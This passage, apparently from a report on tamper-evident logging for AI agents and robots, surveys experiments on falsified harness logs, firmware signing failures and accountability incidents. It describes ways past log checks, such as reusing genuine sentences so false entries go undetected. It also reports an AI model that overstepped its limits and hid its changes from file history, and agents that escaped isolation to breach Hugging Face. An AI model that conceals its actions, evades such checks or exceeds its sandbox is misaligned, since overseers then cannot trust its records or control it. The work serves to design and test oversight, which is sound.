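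The tests in *RuntimeTickets* (2026) included shortened logs and records swapped between runs. In 8,400 checks of altered accounts, the program never wrongly reported that the evidence supported a claim. It returns "unknown" if the chain is broken or evidence is missing. This rule is sensible for an accident investigator, but a company might still delete entries if it prefers "unknown" to the true answer.

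*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals records of AI agents' work. In tests, the system rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. However, whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. The records also contained only about 65% of the evidence expected in the ten test scenarios, because the system does not yet capture some kinds of event.

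### When the harness writes the false entry

Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues in which a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 false records. The team added the chain to the log of aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made aider write false records while it was running. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim that every test had passed, which the model had never made. To falsify the records, the team only had to change the behaviour of one function.

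The team also examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents, mostly coding agents with public source code. A language model read the source code and had to quote the file and lines behind each verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three kept a log that the program only adds to, one of them with a checksum that the program computes itself. The other thirteen did not. A model from another company reached the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the other. The audit did not cover robot software.

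A log can lose entries even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call (a model's request to run a command or edit a file) at a time. If a reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, yet every record looked complete. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

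A robot's harness could have the same flaw. Suppose the model outputs a speed of 3 m/s, and the harness rejects it and prompts the model again. If the log keeps only the second output, the model will look cautious, and an investigator won't learn that the first speed was too high.

### Whether readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false log without a second source. They had five harnesses running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each carry out fourteen programming tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks reproduced faults from real incidents, and six came from a public collection of programming problems. Three language models and a panel of volunteers then read the logs.

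Given the log and two test files, the three models identified the fault that the agent had worked on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. Given only the final code, none did so in more than 17% of runs. An accurate log is therefore very useful for finding out what went wrong.

Tampering was much harder to find. A script copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. The team repaired the script five times, until a model could not reliably tell each original from its altered copy when it compared the two. A model from a second company later told them apart in 61% of cases, slightly better than chance.

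| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the best balance of the two rates, but its alarms would be hard to act on. Suppose someone has altered 100 out of 10,000 logs. At these rates, the model would flag 49 of the altered logs, miss the other 51, and wrongly flag 495 unaltered ones. Only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

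Omissions left readers almost no evidence of tampering. The team asked two of the models directly whether the records from the falsified aider runs were faithful. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. The invented claim about the tests was easier to catch because the log contained no output from those tests. Claude doubted all 14 records with that claim, and DeepSeek doubted 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

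The models also overrated their evidence. For each answer, they had to quote the passages behind it and mark whether anything other than the agent's own words supported each passage. They marked 87% to 96% of the passages as supported, while a mechanical rule found support for 41% to 69%. An investigator who uses a language model to read a robot's log should not rely on the model's rating of the evidence for its conclusions.

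### A record outside the harness

A coding harness has to exchange messages with its model and start programs on the computer. Dai and colleagues used separate software to record both in what they called a ledger. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own log to find events the log had omitted and entries that had been invented or rewritten.

The comparison detected all 28 falsified aider records. The strictest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. The team fixed all the rules before the first run and blocked every network route around the recording software. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions.

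The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had lost tool calls. To confirm that the first check could flag a log at all, the team ran it on 199 unaltered logs paired with ledgers from the wrong runs, and it flagged every one.

There were no false alarms in 84 logs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a warehouse company that compared one log a day from each of 200 robots would average about seven false alarms a day.

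An earlier test shows why the team set the rules in advance. The checks found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms came from the last output of a tool, which the harness logs but never sends to the model. The team had already exempted this output for one log format, and extended the exemption to two more after reading the logs. This change and another late correction reduced the false alarms to one. Because the team adjusted the rules to fit the same logs it tested them on, this result is much weaker evidence than the later test with 84 runs.

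Giving readers the ledger along with the log did not help them name the fault more often, so a program has to compare the two. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs, and the team's stored version took up 2.78 times as much. For the example robot, which produces 550 MB of logs a day, the ledger would take up between 0.6 and 1.5 GB a day.

### What the ledger misses

The ledger of messages cannot reveal false information that the harness gives to both the model and the log. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing the output of a failed test to a pass before it reached either one. The other half of the ledger records the exit code that each program returns when it ends, and the failed test's code did not match the reported pass. This mismatch revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change.

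The code shows only whether a program succeeded. A tool's last output never goes to the model, so if the harness changes its details, the ledger has nothing to compare them with. The one rewrite that went undetected in the strict test was of this kind. The checks also ignore the instructions that the harness writes, since there is no independent record of them.

An attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps. The team gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add an undetectable false statement to each of 50 logs, in two rounds. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded. On a robot, the equivalent would be to repeat a genuine "aisle clear" from ten seconds earlier. A stricter rule, under which each ledger item can support only one log item, caught every attempt in the second round, but it also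 flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

All this assumes the operator is honest, since whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. In the coding experiments, the ledger could be checked against copies kept by the company that supplied the model. Its copies of all 708 exchanges in the strict test matched the ledger byte for byte. The example robot runs its model locally, so no outside company has such copies. The maker would have to send the ledger's anchors to a witness to protect the ledger against later changes by the warehouse company.

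Dai and colleagues registered predictions before each experiment, and 45 of the 59 for the later experiments held as written. They had predicted that the comparison would find at least 90% of invented entries in four log formats, but it found 29 of 34, or 85%. They were too pessimistic in expecting Claude to miss the invented test results even when asked directly. In the audit of frameworks, they required people to agree with the language model on at least 80% of a sample of verdicts about features other than tamper-evident records. People agreed on 26 of 33, just under 79%, so the team drew no conclusions from those parts of the audit. The verdicts on tamper-evident records were not in the sample, so they rest on the two language models.

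### Physical signals as a second account

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software agents that worked on text for a few minutes. *AuthGuard-R* is closer to the warehouse robot, because it proposes a hash-chained log for robots controlled by language models. The log records each decision to accept an action, reject it or ask for approval, along with a digest of the evidence. However, the program that makes these decisions also writes the log, so there is still no separate record to check it against.

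Physical signals could provide a second account of what a robot did, though this is an inference from the software experiments and hasn't been tested. A robot can't injure anyone without moving or pressing against them, and both leave traces that can be recorded without the harness.

| Signal | False or missing entry it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel rotation | A logged speed or distance that is too low | Sliding with the wheels locked |
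| Motor current | An unlogged push against an obstacle | A light touch |
| Acceleration | An unlogged collision or emergency stop | Slow crushing |
| Bumper switch | An unlogged contact at the front | Contact above the bumper |
| Ceiling camera | "Aisle clear" when someone was there | A person hidden by a shelf |

Suppose the robot drove at 1.8 m/s for five seconds before it hit someone, and the harness logged 0.8 m/s. The log would imply that it travelled 4 metres, but the wheel sensors would show 9. The electricity use would differ too, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so reaching 1.8 m/s takes about five times as much energy as reaching 0.8 m/s.

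Wheels slip and sensors drift, so physical measurements never agree exactly. Comparing them needs a tolerance, whereas the checks on coding agents could require an exact match. If the investigator allows a difference of 3%, a harness could log 1.75 m/s instead of 1.8 m/s without raising an alarm. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but lets larger falsifications pass. A maker would have to measure the rates of false alarms and missed falsifications on working robots, as Dai and colleagues did on logs.

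The signals must also reach a separate recorder without passing through the harness. If the harness reads the wheel sensors and forwards the values, it can change them before they reach the recorder, as the altered harness changed the failed test. The safety controller could record the signals along with the bus commands.

Physical signals show what the robot did, but usually not why. If a backdoor makes it drive into someone, the harness's log may still match the wheel sensor readings. The investigator would then need the camera images from just before the movement, which may contain the trigger, and the exact weights the robot was running, which she can identify by their signed hash. With these she can run the model on the same images and see whether it does the same thing.

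## What surveys of devices and products in use show

An experiment on one chip or log can prove that a control can fail, but buyers also want to know how often makers implement it incorrectly in the products they sell. Researchers have counted signed-boot mistakes in tens of thousands of firmware images, mostly from personal computers and servers. Tamper-evident logs for AI agents are so new that few such counts exist, and most of the figures come from the logs' makers.

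### Test keys in finished products

Most personal computers and servers start with firmware that follows the UEFI standard. Like Arm's stack, this firmware keeps one list of signatures to accept and another of signatures to refuse. A master key, the Platform Key, controls who may change the lists, so an attacker with its private half can get their own software accepted.

Each computer maker is supposed to create its own Platform Key and keep the private half in secure hardware. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, makers get much of their firmware from specialist suppliers, who build temporary keys into it for testing, and some makers ship the product without replacing those keys.

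Binarly's *PKfail* is the best-known survey of firmware with untrusted Platform Keys. Binarly, which sells tools for scanning firmware, found these keys in more than 10% of the images in its collection, and in 8% of those from the most recent four years. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024 and covered almost 900 devices. They contained 22 different untrusted keys, several with names that began "DO NOT TRUST".

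At least one of these keys leaked. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, the private half was in a public code repository, encrypted with a four-character password. Binarly's researchers found it in January 2023.

After the study came out in July 2024, Binarly let anyone upload a firmware image for a free check. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports that 791 of the 10,095 images uploaded by September contained an untrusted key. That is 7.8% of the images. Pagani's figure of 8.5% comes from dividing 791 by the 9,304 images without one. The leaked key was in 230 images, or 2.3%, and an attacker could break signed boot on those machines with a key that anyone could have downloaded.

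One test key, which the supplier Insyde created in 2011, appeared in 61 uploaded images. Some of those images also contained certificates from 2023 or 2024, so manufacturers were still putting the key into new products more than ten years later.

These percentages are shares of files, and the surveys count each image once, whether it runs on a million machines or on none. People may also upload images because they already suspect a problem, which would bias the sample.

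Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found that the share of affected devices rose until the study appeared and then fell sharply. By May 2025 they had found none among that year's releases. Publicity seems to have helped, but machines sold earlier keep the bad key until the maker issues new firmware and the owner installs it.

None of Binarly's surveys gives a rate for robots, vehicles or industrial controllers. The rate for laptops is a poor guide to the rate for robots, which have different makers, suppliers and chips. Pagani mentions medical devices, cash machines and voting machines among the devices with test keys, but doesn't say how many there were. A robot maker could easily make the same mistake of shipping a test key, since Arm's start-up software for vehicles also comes with a public test key and a warning not to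 ship it.

### Leaked keys and fixed hashes

Replacing a Platform Key takes a firmware update. Some keys are harder to replace because the chip permanently stores a hash of them, as in Arm's design and Intel's version, Boot Guard. Matrosov and Pagani list three leaks that exposed Boot Guard private keys and other signing keys.

| Leak | Private keys exposed | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| Code for Intel's Alder Lake platform, 2022 | 5 for Boot Guard, 1 for a sensor processor | 47 from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
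| Ransomware attack on MSI, 2023 | 4 for Boot Guard | 116 from MSI |
| Same attack on MSI | 27 for signing firmware images | 57 from MSI |
| Same attack on MSI | 1 Intel key for manufacturers | 14 from several makers |
| Clevo firmware update, 2025 | 2 for Boot Guard | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

Clevo had apparently included its private keys in an update it gave to customers. Not counting that leak, Matrosov and Pagani still found firmware from 2025 that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys, because makers can't easily change the hash once they have set it in a chip.

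Popov (2025), in *Embedded AI Security*, warns of the same problem in the chips inside medical devices and vehicles, where replacing a key may require physical access. He recommends that makers add a list of withdrawn keys or a second check that they can change later, but gives no figures on how many do this. Popov runs a company that develops software for such devices.

Makers also differ in how many keys they use. In the firmware that Matrosov and Pagani examined, Acer had 6 Platform Keys and Lenovo had 154. Six keys are easier to guard, but a leak of one affects far more machines. A robot maker with a single key for every model would have to update its entire fleet after a leak, and if the chips contain that key's hash, it may have to replace the computers.

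Google's security team found that AMD had protected updates to its processors' internal instructions with an example key printed in a NIST publication. Anyone who recognised the key could forge an update that the processors would accept.

### Known flaws and old firmware

Good keys don't help if the signed firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker take over. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) covers a collection of 80,000 UEFI images spanning more than ten years. The average number of flaws per image is falling, but 98% of the firmware released in 2025 contained at least one high-severity flaw. Binarly has a commercial interest in a high number, and a flaw doesn't necessarily give an attacker a practical way in, but even a tenth of that rate would be high.

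Fixes can take several attempts. In January 2025, Supermicro released a fix for a flaw in how its servers check new firmware for their management chips. Binarly found ways to bypass that fix and the next one, and Supermicro finished the repair a year after starting it.

About a quarter of the devices in Binarly's collection had received no firmware updates for two years, and Matrosov and Pagani count these as abandoned. The collection covers around 10,000 fairly recent models, each with at least one release in the past four years. The share is probably higher among all machines in use, since the four-year cutoff excludes the oldest.

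Surveys of firmware images can't count the devices on which someone has switched off signed boot, because an image contains the maker's keys but not the owner's settings. Microsoft is evidently concerned that owners will switch it off, since it warns them against doing so as a workaround for the certificate problem described below.

These surveys also don't measure harm. Binarly's scanners find a weakness in a file. To establish that somebody used it, an investigator would need evidence from the machine itself. Malware that starts before the operating system can hide from the programs that normally collect this evidence, so a lack of reported attacks is only weak reassurance. Criminals have taken an interest in such attacks. The security company ESET found HybridPetya, malware that can get past signed boot on outdated computers, on a website where people share suspicious files. That discovery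 doesn't show how many computers it infected, if any.

### BlackLotus and slow revocation

A signer that discovers a flaw in a program it has signed can withdraw its approval, a step called revocation. On UEFI machines, this means adding the program's hash to a list of programs the machine refuses to run. BlackLotus, malware that takes control of a computer before Windows starts, exploited slow revocation. It used flawed boot managers, the programs that start Windows, with genuine Microsoft signatures.

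Microsoft could not add every vulnerable shim to the revocation list because space is limited. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* explains that a typical machine has about 32 kB for revocation entries. Entries for an earlier flaw, BootHole, had already used 10 kB of this for 150 hashes and three certificates.

The other option is to refuse everything signed under the 2011 Windows certificate. A computer that still uses a boot manager signed under it would then fail to start, so it first needs a new certificate and a new boot manager. System Center Dudes, a site for Windows administrators, lists four steps for the complete repair. Each step depends on the previous one, requires restarts, and can stall if the firmware isn't ready. The flaw was catalogued as CVE-2023-24932 in 2023. In July 2026, ESET wrote that Microsoft would add the 2011 certificate to the blocklist "soon".

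Version numbers take up much less space than hashes. Newer boot programs for Linux and Windows reject any component below a minimum version, much as the warehouse robot rejects an image whose rollback index is too low. But an older signed program may not check the version.

ESET found 11 such programs, small bootloaders called shims that Microsoft had signed so that Linux systems and diagnostic tools could start on ordinary computers. All were flawed, and the shim project had fixed one of the flaws in its source code about ten years earlier. An attacker could copy one to any machine that trusted the relevant Microsoft certificate, even if the owner had never used the software. ESET reported the shims on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, 113 days later. There may be more, because nobody kept a central record of signed shims before 2017, according to HotHardware's *Forgotten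 Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years*.

Even a published revocation may not reach every product. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani compared Microsoft's revocation list with the copy on the website of the UEFI Forum, the group behind the UEFI standard. The Forum's copy lacked some of the revoked hashes, so for more than six months any manufacturer that used it left its devices open to a publicly known attack.

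A robot maker can exclude old images more easily than Microsoft, which signs software for thousands of other companies. The robot maker can exclude them all at once by raising one version counter, provided it keeps an inventory of what it has signed and all of its start-up programs check the counter.

### When the 2011 certificates expired

Microsoft's original certificates for signed boot expired in 2026, after fifteen years. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the certificate for updating the lists of allowed and blocked boot software would expire on 24 June, the one for other companies' boot software on 27 June, and the one for Windows itself on 19 October.

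Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* on 24 October that computers without the replacement Secure Boot certificates still start. According to ESET, this is because UEFI firmware doesn't check a certificate's expiry date when it verifies a signature. The firmware still accepts a program signed under the old certificate unless somebody revokes it.

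Such a computer loses protection against new threats. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), it still receives ordinary Windows updates but can't get a new boot manager, new lists of programs to refuse, or fixes for flaws in the early stages of start-up. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* adds that Microsoft can't sign new versions of these lists with the expired key. The computer will therefore keep accepting old programs even after researchers find flaws in them.

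For a machine that people depend on, it is probably better that firmware doesn't enforce expiry dates. If it did, an infusion pump could fail to start because of a date somebody chose fifteen years earlier, or because its clock was wrong. But because nothing visible happens when the date passes, an owner has little reason to act.

Nobody has published a count of the machines that did not receive the new Secure Boot certificates. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) reports that the June update covered the vast majority of supported consumer computers for which Microsoft has diagnostic data. We can infer little about industry from this, because a factory computer without an internet connection doesn't send Microsoft that data. Microsoft (2026) also acknowledges that it blocks some devices from receiving the new certificates.

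Older and more specialised machines are the most likely to miss the new Secure Boot certificates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) explains that organisations have to plan the update themselves for servers and internet-connected devices. Unsupported versions of Windows don't receive the certificates unless the owner pays for extended support. Some computers also need new firmware from their manufacturer first, and Microsoft warns that manufacturers may provide it only for products they still support.

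### Machines that run for twenty years

Many industrial machines last longer than the support for the computers inside them. Suppose a factory bought a packaging machine in 2016 with a built-in Windows 10 computer, and the machine's control card works only with that version. The factory can't move to Windows 11 without replacing the card. TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* confirms that specialist hardware keeps some organisations on Windows 10, and puts the price of extended updates at $427 per device for three years. That is little compared with the cost of the machine, but the updates end in 2028, and the machine may be usable for eight more years.

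Before then, the certificates that Windows uses to recognise Microsoft's update servers will expire, in May or June 2027 depending on the version. Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) says that computers without replacement certificates will lose access to Windows Update, although administrators of supported systems can restore it by installing the missing update by hand. Computers that get their updates from a company's own update server aren't affected.

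New machines will face the same problem later. Windows Report's *Microsoft Explains What Happens if PCs Miss June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline* says the 2023 certificates should last until 2038. A machine installed in 2026 and used for twenty years would still be in use eight years after they expire.

The warehouse robot runs Linux under its manufacturer's own keys, so none of Microsoft's dates apply to it. Its owner depends instead on the manufacturer, a much smaller company, to keep a private key safe and usable for as long as the robots work. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt in year nine, nobody can sign another fix, though the robots will still start and every check will still pass. A buyer could ask the manufacturer to leave the key with a trustee, who would release it to a successor if the company closed, but someone could also steal the key from the trustee.

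### Two log products of 2026

None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a new product that could help fill this gap, a free Python package of about 5,300 lines that Brian Kuan wrote to run inside an AI agent. The package adds a line to a hash-chained log for each tool call, model call, approval or access to data. It stores hashes and shortened summaries instead of the original values, and removes personal data by searching for common patterns.

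Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission, which is useful to a customer. But this openness leaves the log with the weakness of any plain chain, which Help Net Security points out: a company holding its own log can delete an embarrassing day's records and reseal the rest. Resealing can also hide edits, so the chain doesn't prove that nobody altered a record, although Help Net Security says it does.

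Kuan proposes an outside witness and plans to fund the project by running one as a paid service. A witness can't help with actions the package never recorded, but halo-record can also accept records from gateways and other tools. These records come closer to the second account that Zhao's proof requires, as long as someone other than the vendor controls them.

Kuan acknowledges that few people use it. He told Help Net Security that "it's early" and that most adopters are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He says vendors volunteer because a checkable log helps them close sales, but he gives no figures.

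The TRACE specification goes further by tying the record to attestation. The company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification. Infosecurity Magazine explains that a TRACE record links an agent's actions to the software that ran, the policies in force, the kinds of data involved and the tools the agent used. TRACE relies on AMD processors that encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, a self-contained computer simulated in software, so that the server's administrators can't read it. Users can also anchor the records in a transparency log.

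If the hardware is secure, the record's reader learns that a particular program produced it, in memory that the server's owner could not read. This guards against an operator who secretly swaps the logging program for a dishonest one, which Halo-record can't do even with a witness. Stolen attestation keys and events that the approved program never records remain a problem. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that with TRACE "we can [...] prove what they actually did", but for the warehouse robot TRACE could at best prove which command the harness issued. The robot would also need a processor with similar protection, since TRACE's makers designed it for data centres.

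The main adoption figure for TRACE is nearly 135,000 downloads of its software library within ten weeks, or about 1,900 a day. Automated systems often download the same package again each time they test a program, so a single company could account for thousands of downloads without using TRACE in a product. Neither project has published the number of working installations or the number of disputes in which its records helped establish the facts.

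### Apple's published software images

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is a large system that combines signed images with a transparency log. Its servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone and run only software that Apple has signed. Apple also records the hash of each release in a public, append-only log and publishes the images so that outside researchers can examine them.

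Before sending a request, the iPhone checks the servers' attestations against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it. Signed boot alone would not stop Apple from secretly signing and running an image to spy on one customer, but the customer's phone would send nothing to a server running that image unless Apple put the image in the log, where anyone could notice it.

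A robot maker could copy most of this. It could log the hash of every software image, publish the images or let a few outside laboratories inspect them, and have each robot attest to the image it booted. But the robot has no equivalent of the phone, a separate device that belongs to the person at risk and can withhold something the server needs. The robot gets its pictures from its own camera and its power from its own battery, so a worker in the aisle has nothing to withhold, and the robot will drive towards her even if its software is not in the log.

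The nearest substitute is to make something else the robot needs depend on the check. The warehouse's traffic system could assign routes only to robots whose attested software is in the log, or the safety controller could keep the motors off until it has confirmed this. However, the warehouse company runs the traffic system and can physically tamper with the safety controller. An insurer could require daily proof of the check as a condition of cover. This would give someone outside the company a reason to look, but only after the robot had already been driving.

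## Incidents in which the model or the operator was at fault

Binarly's scanners can find a leaked key in a firmware file, but they cannot detect a manufacturer misusing a valid key or an operator withholding an intact log. Evidence about such conduct comes from courts, regulators and companies' own investigations. In the first three cases below, which involve cars, the party at issue signed the software or held the records. In the other three, AI agents misbehaved on computers but moved no machinery, so these cases are relevant to the warehouse robot's logs but not to collisions.

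### Volkswagen's genuine software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. The engine's control software detected when the car was on a test stand from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during tests but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

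The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress in October 2015 that a few software engineers were responsible for the cheating on emissions tests, and that the company had not decided to cheat. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars under false statements, and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

The official test results were accurate because the cars were clean on the test stand. If the test laboratory had kept a hash-chained log, every entry would have been unchanged and true. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed the discrepancy on technical problems and unusual driving conditions.

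Signed boot and attestation would have accepted Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, because it came from the manufacturer. A second record, from instruments Volkswagen didn't control, exposed the cheating. Publishing every software image for inspection, as Apple does for its AI servers, might also have helped, although an inspector would have had to recognise a few suspicious conditions in a very large program.

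A robot maker could cheat in the same way, with software that detects the padded dummy safety inspectors use and slows the robot whenever one is present. Inspectors should therefore also measure the robot's speed on an ordinary working day, without warning and with their own equipment.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

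Cruise's staff had video of the dragging when they met officials the next day, but they did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm also concluded that the staff had shown bad judgment but had not set out to deceive anyone. Cruise's written crash reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

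The taxi's records contained the evidence, but Cruise didn't pass all of it on. A hash chain would not have made the company mention the worst part of the video, though anchoring the chain with the regulator could have made the omission easier to find. If each taxi had sent the regulator a root hash and an entry count every minute, an official could have demanded every entry from the first contact to the final stop and checked that none was missing. This would still have required the official to suspect an omission and ask for the entries. A rule requiring taxis to send the regulator the full minute of records after any contact automatically would not depend on the official's suspicion or the company's candour.

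The taxi's software was also wrong about the crash. It classified the impact as a collision from the side, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. A seal would have preserved that error in the log. The wheel sensor data were a better guide to the injury, since they would show that the car travelled another 6 metres after it first stopped.

### The Tesla data that a hacker recovered

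On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system went through a junction near Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The driver, George McGee, told police that he had dropped his phone and looked down, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

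Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, and Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that about two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and said it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the visit.

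Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers back from the highway patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching the computer on. The hacker objected because this could trigger a software update and overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy of the storage instead, and within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with the server's confirmation.

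Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that the snapshot showed McGee had time to react, so Tesla would never have hidden it. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said Tesla had deceived investigators for years about data it received before the police reached the scene. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it.

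It is still unclear what happened to the copy on Tesla's server. An Autopilot software manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted it, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists the case as pending.

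Both sides used the recovered snapshot to support their case. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. If the car was traveling at a constant 62 mph, the speed Insurance Journal gives, these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The snapshot showed what the car detected and when, but the jury had to decide whether the car should have warned McGee and how much he was to blame for not watching the road.

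An anchor with an outside witness would have proved that the snapshot existed, and a court could have used its hash to check that the hacker had recovered the right file. But it couldn't have restored a deleted file unless somebody other than Tesla had a full copy. The car could have sent an encrypted copy to a trustee, under rules for releasing the key after a serious crash. A simpler safeguard would be to exempt any record of a collision from automatic deletion. The server's confirmation was useful as evidence, stored outside Tesla's offices, that Tesla had received the data.

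Stronger boot security might have left the plaintiffs without the crash data. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. The Berlin researchers who glitched Tesla's computers made a related complaint about camera recordings. A maker that locks its computers against thieves should therefore give investigators a way to read the records. After an accident with the warehouse robot, the first step should be to copy its storage before anyone restarts it.

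### A model that covered up its changes

The car cases involved people with reasons to present a record favourably, but a model can also hide what it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model the company released only to selected partners, describes cases in which early versions broke a rule and then covered it up. In one, the model got around a limit on what it was allowed to change and kept its changes out of the file history, which developers use to see who changed what. In another, it concealed that it had seen the correct answer to a problem.

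Anthropic says the model rarely takes such misaligned actions and was, by almost every available measure, the best-aligned model the company had trained. It also says the rare failures can be very concerning because the model is so capable. Even a low failure rate can produce many failures if a model acts often. If the robot's model falsified one log entry in a million, a robot that logs 864,000 entries a day would have a false one on most days, and a fleet of 200 would have about 170 a day.

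A file history is a weak record of an agent's actions if the agent can change files without adding to it. If the storage system kept its own list of every write, out of the agent's reach, a program could compare the two. A write missing from the file history would expose the concealment, even if the change itself looked harmless. Signed boot would not help, because the misbehaving model was running Anthropic's own weights.

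Anthropic examined these cases partly by analysing the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights and considerable expertise. A warehouse company is unlikely to have either, so comparing two records is the more practical check for an operator.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

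Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at that point whose agents were responsible or which model was behind them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

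Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, an average of about 160 actions an hour. The total may have been higher, because the timeline includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

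The agents had taken over a computer rented by a third party and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this computer and matched them with logs from its own servers to work out which commands the agents had run. Much of the reconstruction therefore relies on files that the agents could have deleted.

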